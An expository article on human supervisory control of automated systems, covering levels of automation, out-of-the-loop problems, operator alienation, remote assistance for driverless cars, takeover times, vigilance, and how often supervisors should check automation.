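# Supervisory control of automated systems: benefits, risks, and how familiarity and feedback affect operator alienation

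## What it means to supervise an automated system

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person plans the work, instructs the machine, monitors it and corrects it. On the night shift at a chemical plant, for example, a computer holds the temperature and pressure in each reactor by moving valves many times a minute, while an operator sits in front of screens in a control room. The operator decides what the plant should do, sets up the computer to do it, and notices and fixes problems, but touches nothing for most of the night. Pilots flying on autopilot and technicians in charge of factory robots do similar work.

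The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, compare the computer to a subordinate. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back a summary of the results. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines supervisory control as an arrangement in which a person uses a computer to help interpret what is happening and gives subgoals to a computer, which pursues them automatically.

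In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer has to close a control loop. It measures the reactor's temperature, compares the reading with a target, moves a valve and measures again, without human intervention. Sheridan and Hennessy allow a broader sense, in which the computer only combines raw data into a readable display, or turns a broad command into detailed actions without checking the result. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because nearly everything the night operator knows about the reactor comes through the equipment being supervised.

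### What the supervisor does

Sheridan, in *Automation*, a short undated essay, divides supervision into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. For example, an operator on the night shift might plan by reading the production schedule and deciding to switch one reactor to a new product at midnight. The operator programs the change by entering the new target temperatures and the rate of change, then monitors it for hours, checking that the readings follow the expected course. When the pressure starts to climb at three in the morning, the operator compares two gauges and diagnoses a clogged filter on the outlet line. The operator intervenes by taking the line off automatic control and opening a bypass valve by hand. By the end of the shift, the operator has learned that the new product clogs filters and that the next changeover should run more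 slowly.

These functions operate on different timescales. Sheridan and Hennessy, who use a five-step version without a separate step for diagnosis, describe them as nested loops. Monitoring and small adjustments alternate quickly. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and what the supervisor learns may not change the planning until much later. The division of work between person and machine also varies with the state of the plant. In the nuclear stations of the time, electronics triggered the emergency systems in an extreme abnormality, and the operators took the follow-up actions. The operators handled less threatening failures entirely themselves.

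Supervising an automated system involves more than monitoring it, although monitoring takes up most of the hours. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) distinguishes the two roles. Someone who only monitors waits for a critical event, such as a needle moving too far. A supervisor can also choose a plan for dealing with a failure, steer the system to a new goal, and decide from moment to moment what to control by hand. Even an operator who normally only monitors is expected to do all of this when the process fails.

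### How much the machine does

The level of automation is the share of a task that the machine performs without the person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised a ten-step scale for it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying undersea vehicles and manipulators that people operate remotely. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gives a nine-step version. The table condenses this version into bands and applies each one to the clogged filter.

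| Level | What the computer does | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out the remedy and opens the bypass |
| 2–4 | Suggests many options, ranks them, or recommends one | The screen shows one or more remedies and the operator acts |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The bypass opens when the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The bypass opens after a countdown that the operator can stop |
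| 7–9 | Chooses and acts, informing the person always (7), on request (8) or not at all (9) | The bypass opens, and the operator may or may not find out |

Sheridan uses the scale to challenge how pilots, air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists have for years debated whether people should stay "in the loop". He thinks the debate is really about which level of the scale to use, a question with more than two possible answers.

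Two systems at the same level of automation can leave the person with different parts of the work, which a single number doesn't show. Kaber and Endsley therefore describe a taxonomy that splits a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigns each part to the human, the computer or both. They reserve the label "supervisory control" for the ninth of their ten levels, where the person shares in the monitoring and the computer does everything else. Sheridan uses the term much more broadly, so an operator who draws up the night's plan and approves each major step would count as a supervisor for him but fall at a lower level in Kaber and Endsley's taxonomy.

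### Following the process

Researchers disagree about what "out of the loop" means. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of the phrase's earliest uses in a 1972 patent on automated aircraft control. Some researchers apply it to anyone who has given up physical control, which would put the night operator out of the loop from the start of the shift. Kaber and Endsley likewise class all supervising and monitoring as out-of-the-loop work. Others use the phrase only for people who have stopped following the situation.

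Merat and colleagues, a working group from universities, research institutes and vehicle makers in Europe, North America and Japan, disagreed at first about what "the loop" was. They added a middle state, "on the loop", for a driver who has handed over the controls but still monitors the road. For supervisors, the useful definition of the loop is based on following the situation. Nobody in the control room works the valves by hand, so physical control cannot distinguish an operator who could step in now from one who has lost track of the plant. In this sense, an operator is out of the loop when he or she no longer follows the system well enough to act on it. The change from watching the automation to controlling the task oneself is a takeover, and an operator who is out of the loop begins it without an adequate understanding of what the system is doing.

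Such an operator lacks situation awareness, a term the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a page from the engineering association, gives her three parts: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means and projecting what it will do next. At the plant, this means seeing that the pressure has risen, realising that the outlet is clogging and expecting the relief valve to open within minutes if nobody acts. An operator can do the first without the other two. Kaber and Endsley tested all three in a laboratory task by freezing a simulation at random moments and questioning the participants about it.

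Perceiving a number takes little more than looking at the right screen. Understanding and anticipation also require a mental model, a person's internal picture of how the system works, used to predict its behaviour. Sheridan's glossary calls this representation "hypothetical", which is apt because nobody can inspect it directly. In *Automation*, he describes the art of inferring people's mental models as still very primitive.

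A mental model can be definite and wrong, and Sheridan's 1984 paper measures how definite it is without regard to whether it is correct. Suppose sixteen faults could explain the rising pressure and the operator thinks them all equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Sheridan calls any reduction in this uncertainty knowledge. An operator who becomes certain of one fault has 4 bits of knowledge, even if it is the wrong fault. An operator who gives one fault a probability of a half and two others a quarter each still has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, and so has 2.5 bits of knowledge.

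Correctness needs a second measure, which Sheridan calls calibration. It compares the operator's probabilities, *p*, with a reference set, *q*, which may be the truth or another person's beliefs. One version adds up *q* log(*q*/*p*) over all the possible faults, so a larger total means a worse match. If the operator gives zero probability to a fault that has any chance of being present, the total is infinite. Sheridan thinks this is appropriate, because no amount of evidence can restore a person's belief in an explanation they give no credibility at all. For example, an operator who has completely ruled out a broken gauge will keep treating its false readings as evidence about the reactor.

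### Alienation

Being out of the loop is a momentary state. Alienation is a supervisor's broader separation from the task, from understanding and control of it, and from responsibility for the result. In the study of work, Shepard used the term in *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role* to mean separation from the work role, and asked whether craft, mechanised and automated production differ in how much they integrate workers into that role.

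Sheridan raised the issue of alienation under computer control in a 1980 *MIT Technology Review* article, "Computer Control and Human Alienation". Looking back in 2014, he described users who often do not understand how the automation works or why it is doing what it does, and who do not quite trust it. They also sometimes overestimate its knowledge, which gets them into trouble in unusual conditions.

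*Automation* has his full list, which runs to twelve items in no obvious order. They sort, roughly, into four kinds of loss:

- Separation: physical and temporal distance from the task, desocialisation (less contact with other people), and unemployment, whether threatened or actual.
- Lost understanding: technological illiteracy, mystification together with misplaced trust, and intimidation by the computer's power.
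- Lost control: the centralisation of control in management's hands and its loss by workers, erratic mental workload, the diffusion and abandonment of responsibility, and a sense of enslavement.
- Lost worth: deskilling, and the sense of not being productive.

Some items could be grouped differently. Unemployment takes away worth as well as separating people from the task, and intimidation might belong under control. The bigger difficulty is that Sheridan offers the list as a definition, without measurements, and it mixes circumstances (distance from the task), feelings (enslavement) and conduct (abandoning responsibility). The list doesn't show that the twelve items share a cause or occur together; an operator may, for instance, understand the plant perfectly well and still feel useless.

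Sheridan writes that trust in a machine involves reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, explication of intention, usefulness and the user's dependence on it. A designer might start with familiarity, which comes from training and experience, and explication of intention, a form of feedback that shows the supervisor what the automation is about to do and why. A company can improve both without settling who controls the plant or how many people it employs. Sheridan and Hennessy expect a supervisor's trust to become more appropriate with experience, provided that the system gives reasonable feedback. Without feedback, years of experience might only strengthen a supervisor's mistaken belief.

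A brief lapse of attention differs from alienation. The night operator might look away for two minutes and miss the first rise in pressure, but when an alarm sounds, the operator looks back, sees what has happened and knows what to do. The lapse may do no harm. An alienated operator can be fully attentive and see the pressure rise, but cannot say why the computer has left the valve shut, doubts that intervening would help, and regards the outcome as the computer's responsibility. A louder alarm would fix the lapse but do very little for the alienation, which comes from the way the job is set up and so persists from shift to shift. Each problem can worsen the other. For example, people find it hard to keep watching a process that they neither understand nor feel responsible for.

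### Bainbridge's paradox

Usually nobody designs such a job on purpose. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains how it comes about. She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little thought behind it. Broadly, the operator has to watch that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, either take over or call someone who can.

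Both duties depend on what a person gains by controlling the process. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the plant, which manual operators used to build by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Watching requires sustained attention and a standard for judging the computer, even though the company installed the computer because it outperforms the operator. Bainbridge describes a paradox in which automation removes the operator from on-line control but leaves them a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

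Strauch, a retired accident investigator, recalls in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation* that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems altogether to eliminate human error. Bainbridge's paper gave reasons to think that this would make things worse. The paper was only a few pages long, but Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing it by November 2016 and judged that the problems it raised were still unresolved.

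Bainbridge's discussion qualifies the phrase "only possible". Where stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine can shut itself down and nobody has to take over quickly. Some plants can also wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Where alarms are frequent, handling them gives the operator plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it. The paradox is strongest in a system that hardly ever fails and cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

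## What supervision gains in normal operation and loses when automation fails

Companies keep creating the job Bainbridge described because automation does most routine work better than people do. A controller holds a reactor at its target temperature as well at four in the morning as at noon. Bainbridge points out that when engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer makes it faster than a person, considers more variables and applies the criteria more exactly.

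Waymo's robotaxis, which run in six US cities, are a large recent example. Waymo gave their crash record in a February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, whose office published it with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Over 127 million driverless miles, Waymo counted 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have in the same areas. That record reflects both the cars and the staff who advise them remotely, so it doesn't show how much the staff contributed.

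Automation can also lighten the supervisor's work. In a preliminary study that Bainbridge summarises, Ekkers and colleagues (1979) found less stress, lower workload and better health among operators whose process was easy to control, whether by hand or through adequate automatic systems. This benefit disappears if checking the machine takes as much effort as doing the task. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

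The largest economic gain is usually capacity. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes US air traffic control as already close to its limits, with much more traffic expected. The council ruled out simply hiring more controllers and giving each less airspace. If controllers cannot divide the work further, each has to handle more traffic, and automation is the obvious way to make that possible.

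### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a quantity called fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, build it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to standard. Then:

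fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots a supervisor can help while one robot runs unattended, and the added 1 counts that robot. If each warehouse robot runs for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can in principle look after 20.

That person would never have a spare moment, and the robots would have to ask for help in strict rotation. Real requests bunch together. Two robots get stuck in the same minute and then none for the next five, and the supervisor can't use the quiet minutes to deal with requests that have not arrived yet. For one supervisor and requests that arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average delay before help begins:

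mean wait = service time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the supervisor is busy, and the formula assumes that most requests are short and a few are long. If requests take one minute on average, the mean wait is 1 minute at *u* = 0.5, 4 minutes at 0.8, 9 minutes at 0.9 and 19 minutes at 0.95. A supervisor who is busy half the time could handle almost twice as many robots, but requests would then wait about nine times as long on average.

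The formula overstates the delay for a small group of robots, since a robot that is already waiting cannot make another request. With this corrected, a supervisor of 20 of the warehouse robots would be busy about 87 per cent of the time, and a robot would wait about three minutes for each minute of help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the fan-out estimate by adding waiting time to interaction time. Their waiting time includes the time before an operator notices that a vehicle needs attention, which depends on the operator's situation awareness and would not show up in a count of requests.

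Sharing one queue among many supervisors greatly shortens the wait. If 70 people draw from the same queue and each is busy 90 per cent of the time, a request that takes one minute to handle waits only two or three seconds on average, because somebody is nearly always about to become free. A large operator can keep its staff busy and still answer quickly, as long as the machines need help independently of one another.

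### Remote assistance for driverless cars

The people who assist driverless cars do a reduced form of supervision, because the cars do most of the monitoring themselves. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents answer questions from cars rather than watching a car or a group of cars. A car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, an agent replies with information or advice, and the car's software decides whether to use it. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next question, probably from a different car.

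In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, or fewer when part of the fleet is parked. The Chinese company WeRide said in its 2025 results that it had gone from one remote assistant for every 10 vehicles in 2024 to one for every 40, and that this had materially reduced its labour cost per vehicle.

An outsider cannot tell from these ratios alone how close the staff are to their limit. The fan-out formula also depends on how often a car asks for help and how long the help takes. If each answer took 20 seconds of an agent's time, for example, 43 cars would keep the agent constantly busy once each car asked about every 14 minutes. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) criticizes all seven companies for refusing to tell Markey how often their staff step in. Waymo did say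 that requests per mile have fallen, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers.

Motional, another of the seven, disclosed that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6 per cent after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. As Bainbridge would have predicted, the engineers automated the requests they understood, and other requests now make up a larger share of what people handle.

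The letters, together with follow-up answers to Markey's office, also describe the network delay between car and assistant and what the assistant may do.

| Company | One-way network delay | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Advise; a tool for nudging a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph had seen no use outside training |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own |
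| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Advise and, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Aurora (trucks) | Not disclosed | Advise |

Markey's office considers the variation in these delays a serious danger, citing research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving unsafe. But only Tesla allows anything like ordinary remote driving, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice unsafe. Network delay is also a small part of the total. Waymo says advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a car requests it, and most of that time must be spent finding an agent and waiting for the agent to look at the scene and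 choose a reply.

On 20 December 2025 the cars' problems stopped being independent, because a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and the traffic signals went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but their requests came in a spike and formed a backlog. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). With the staffing Waymo reported two months later, 1,500 simultaneous requests would come to about 21 for each agent on duty worldwide. If each request took a minute, the last car would wait about 20 minutes, even if the agents handled no requests from other cities.

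The backlog spread to other channels. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a City Hall hearing that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Staff had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might need to free one particular car before any of the rest could move. A system that sends each car's question separately to whichever assistant is free is badly suited to that problem.

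Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here, because Waymo's rule about confirming dark signals, written for a much smaller fleet, determined how many requests the managers had to staff for. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they need to ask less often. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and can take robotaxis out of service when the assistants have too much to do.

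California has also changed its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Companies must also report every car immobilised in a traffic lane, how many minutes it was immobilised, and whether several stopped at once. Under the definition in California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), however, a car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for five minutes, receives its advice and drives on would apparently not count, so the figures may leave out most of the waiting that the queue causes.

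### Recovery at different levels of automation

A supervisor who responds immediately may still do the task worse than someone who had been doing it all along. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a car-navigation task. Participants chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions. The level of assistance ranged from none, through recommendations and decisions the person could approve or veto, to full automation. Then the expert system failed and everyone had to choose unaided.

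People who had relied on the system took longer to decide after it failed, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The decline was mainly in understanding, since participants under full automation could still report the basic facts about the route but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route compares the options and remembers why one was better, but a person watching a program choose can skip that comparison.

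In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided the four parts of a simulated control task, from monitoring to implementation, between person and computer in different ways. Thirty people performed the task, and the automation failed several times during the trials. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen action. After a failure, they recovered worse if the computer had been carrying out the actions.

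Automating the choice between options, by contrast, lowered workload and raised situation awareness, although overall performance improved only slightly. This seems to conflict with the navigation experiment, where handing the decision to the computer reduced understanding. The pace of the work may explain the difference. In a fast control task, a person relieved of choosing has more time to look around, while in route planning there is little to understand apart from the choice. If so, designers cannot predict from the level of automation alone whether supervisors will stay aware of the situation.

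Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Weighing two lists takes time, and the participants seem to have gained little from the second one.

### Whether the trade-off holds in real plants

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 such experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, ordering the conditions within each by how much of the task the automation did. More automation was associated with better routine performance and, while the automation worked, lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

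The losses grew unevenly along the scale and were most likely where the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. At the chemical plant, a screen that identifies which filter has probably clogged would be on the safer side of this boundary, while one that recommends opening the bypass would cross it. The recommendation saves the operator a decision, but it also removes a prompt to think about how the bypass will affect the rest of the plant.

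Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the result applied where it matters most. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) describes their test with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station's control room. They varied the degree of automation and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. If so, its failure to find a trade-off is weaker evidence against the effect.

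Several differences between the two kinds of study could account for the disagreement:

- **Expertise.** Laboratory participants often learn the task that day. Professional operators know the process from years of work and can reconstruct what the automation was doing from a few readings.
- **Share of the job.** In an experiment the automation may do nearly everything there is to do. In a control room it handles some procedures while the crew carries on with others, so the operators never become mere spectators.
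- **Time.** A laboratory task punishes a delay of seconds. Many plant processes allow minutes, in which a crew can recover its understanding before the measured outcome gets worse.
- **Statistical power.** Professional crews are scarce and expensive. A study with few of them can miss a real effect, particularly when the crews differ a good deal from one another.

If any of the first three explanations is right, the trade-off is real but conditional; if the last is right, it was present all along. Researchers could distinguish between them by giving experts a fast task and novices a slow one, with the same automation and the same failures. The 18 experiments are good evidence about people with little experience and little time, which describes a fair number of actual supervisors, but weaker evidence about an experienced crew in a slow plant.

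Most of these experiments also measure what people do once a failure is apparent. A supervisor who misses the failure altogether does even worse.

### Why taking over takes time

In Bainbridge's account, manual operators who came in early to get a feel for the plant built up a store of predictions and decisions to use later, rather than memorising gauge readings. They might know, for instance, that a tank would need draining in ten minutes or that a particular pump was best left alone. A supervisor who has to act at once has no such store and must rely on minimum information.

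Taking over is harder because something has usually already gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs to take unusual actions and have more skill than average, perhaps after months without practice. Automatic control can also conceal a fault by compensating for it. As the filter at the chemical plant clogs, the controller opens a valve a little further each minute and the pressure stays normal. The problem becomes visible only when the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. The operator then takes over a process that is already at the edge of its range, though its readings looked normal until moments before.

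*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control after a request or a critical event. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had been through a takeover before, and slower with a phone or tablet in their hands. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, cite similar figures from a test track, where drivers responded to an urgent alert in 2.3 seconds, or 2.1 when there was a visible threat. When the alert came in four stages, starting with a polite notice and a countdown, the average response took 17 seconds, presumably because the drivers had been told they had time.

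A hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver understands the situation. In one simulator experiment that Schwarz and colleagues describe, drivers received a warning either five or seven seconds before reaching an obstacle. They could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but with five seconds' warning, more of them braked and they had less time to check their blind spots. Drivers given seven seconds used part of the extra time to decide what to do.

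Schwarz and colleagues studied the period after a driver physically takes control. Twenty people each made two half-hour drives in a large moving-base simulator, answering trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. Five, 10 or 30 seconds before an event such as roadworks, a sharp curve or a slow vehicle ahead, a chime and a sign told them to take control. The researchers recorded when drivers took control, where they looked, and how steadily the car held its speed and lane position, in five-second steps for up to a minute afterwards.

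Drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds after the physical takeover to return to normal driving. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 80 metres in the 2.7 seconds it takes to resume control, and almost 600 metres in the next 20 seconds. The exact length of the delay is uncertain because Schwarz and colleagues calculated some steering measures over a moving 15-second window, which can carry an early wobble forward and make recovery look slower. But they also cite an earlier study in which drivers took around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely, so the method is unlikely to explain the delay. Both studies measure driving and gaze, which show only indirectly what the driver has understood, and a driver could hold the lane well while still unaware of a motorcycle coming up behind.

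The experiment was also easier for drivers than a real failure can be, because the car always signaled that they needed to take over. If automation fails without warning, the driver has to notice the problem before any of these intervals begins.

Remote assistants for driverless cars need the same two kinds of time. An assistant may begin typing a reply within seconds, but hasn't been following that car and has to work out the scene from what its cameras show. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The finding doesn't establish whether the assistant misjudged the scene or saw an outdated picture of it. The car acted on the advice, although Waymo says its software can reject suggestions.

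Bainbridge's advice to designers depends on how quickly a failure develops. If it takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. With slightly slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are second nature.

Driverless vehicles follow the first rule when they stop without waiting for a person. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers a request for help, for example by pulling off the motorway. Stopping gives the remote assistant all the time they need, as long as the vehicle has stopped somewhere harmless. During the San Francisco blackout, many of the waiting cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation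 fire that had caused the power cut.

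## Why attention drifts away from a reliable machine

Many failures give no warning, unlike those in most takeover experiments. If a temperature sensor at the chemical plant drifts, the controller will hold the reactor at the wrong temperature while the screen shows a normal reading, until somebody checks that reading against another instrument. The strain of keeping watch, the pull of other work, and boredom each make that check less likely.

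### Long watches, other work and boredom

People become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth studied it for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines on long patrols. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that stepped round a blank dial once a second and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, 26 per cent in the second half-hour and 28 per cent in the last. Bainbridge drew on this research when she set a limit of about half an hour for watching a display on which very little happens.

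Some of the decline may come from caution rather than poorer perception. An observer who sees a doubtful movement has to decide whether to report it. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the best rule is to report a signal only when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely with a signal as without one, where *p* is the share of events that are signals. That threshold is 1 when half the events are signals and 99 when one in a hundred is. Someone who learns during the watch that signals are rare will raise the threshold and miss more signals, even if their eyesight is as good as before.

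Competing tasks can draw attention away even in the first minute of a shift, before anyone is tired. The night operator may be busy writing up the log or dealing with a second reactor when the sensor drifts.

Boredom comes from having too little to do, and a supervisor's mind may wander even while his or her eyes stay on the screen. It is easily confused with the vigilance decrement, which has the opposite cause. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews evidence that people find keeping watch demanding.

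In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mary Cummings and colleagues had participants supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half the time distracted, and they found it harder to keep their attention on the task as the session went on.

The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 per cent below the best, because he returned his attention to the vehicles often enough to help when they needed it. This strategy works if the supervisor happens to look at the right times, or if the system alerts the supervisor when to step in. It is much riskier with a drifting sensor, which gives no sign that anything needs attention.

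### Missed failures when people have other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, directly tested the effect of competing tasks. Forty people took part in two experiments, using a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered with a joystick to keep a marker on target, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and monitored a set of engine gauges, all at the same time. An automatic routine detected and corrected most gauge malfunctions, and participants had to notice and respond to the ones it missed.

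The researchers varied how many malfunctions the routine caught. For some participants it caught a constant 14 or 9 out of every 16, and for others it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant automation detected 33 per cent of the malfunctions that the routine missed, compared with 82 per cent for participants with variable automation. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they detected nearly every malfunction whether the automation was constant or variable.

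Participants missed malfunctions when they also had to attend to steering and fuel and the automation's performance stayed constant. They could see the malfunctions, and half an hour of watching did not in itself make them miss any. Calling the constant automation "reliable" is slightly misleading, because one version missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions. The constant and variable automation also caught the same share on average, about 72 per cent. Participants with variable automation may have kept checking because they had seen its performance change and could not assume that it would perform as well in the next ten minutes as in the last.

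These failures were far more frequent than those in a real cockpit or control room. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. About half the participants who had other tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it near the end of the session than near the beginning. When failures are this rare, the effects of time on watch and competing tasks evidently add together.

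An earlier study, *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task with and without Computer Aiding* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), found no reliable evidence that people with a computer aid were worse at detecting the conflicts it missed. Participants monitored simulated air traffic for two hours, some with an aid that pointed out aircraft on conflicting courses. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. The 1993 results suggest that the study may have found no effect because participants had only one task. But with two failures per person, it could also have missed a modest effect.

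Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Experience with a machine may even make complacency worse if the machine never fails during that time, which is one reason to include failures in training.

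### How often it pays to check

Supervisors who have other work cannot check the automation continuously, and it would be wasteful to try. The best interval between checks depends on three quantities. Each check costs *c*, counting the other work it displaces. Failures arrive at a rate *f*, and each does damage at a rate *d* until the supervisor notices it. If the supervisor checks at intervals of *T*, the checks cost *c*/*T* per hour. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 before the next check reveals it, and does damage *dT*/2. The total cost per hour is:

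*c*/*T* + *fdT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where −*c*/*T*² + *fd*/2 = 0. Solving for *T* gives:

best interval = √(2*c*/(*fd*))

Suppose comparing two temperature readings costs $1 of the operator's time, and an unnoticed sensor fault spoils $200 of product per hour. The table shows the best policy for a sensor that fails once every 100 hours and for one that fails once every 10,000 hours.

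| | Fails every 100 hours | Fails every 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average delay before noticing a fault | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Average damage from each fault | $100 | $1,000 |
| Cost of checks and damage together, per hour | $2.00 | $0.20 |

When failures become a hundred times rarer, an operator is justified in checking one tenth as often. The plant is much better off overall, but each fault lasts ten times as long and does ten times the damage. An investigator who looked only at one such fault would see an operator who had not checked the sensor for hours.

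The formula also helps to explain the 1993 results. With nothing else to do, a participant loses almost nothing by looking at the gauges, so *c* and the best interval are both close to zero. Adding steering and fuel management raises both. But the formula does not explain why people with constant automation did so much worse than people with variable automation, since the average failure rate was the same for both groups. Explaining that difference requires considering how people estimate the failure rate and how sure they are of their estimate.

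Operators usually have little evidence of how reliable a machine is. If it has run for *n* hours without a failure, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. After 1,000 trouble-free hours, roughly six months of full-time shifts, they can rule out only rates higher than one failure in 333 hours. At that rate, the sensor would need a check about every two hours. Ten-hour intervals would be enough if it failed no more than once in 10,000 hours, but establishing that with the same confidence would take 30,000 trouble-free hours, or about 15 years of work. A supervisor who relaxes after a good month is therefore relying on far too little evidence, and one who rarely checks may have missed failures during that month.

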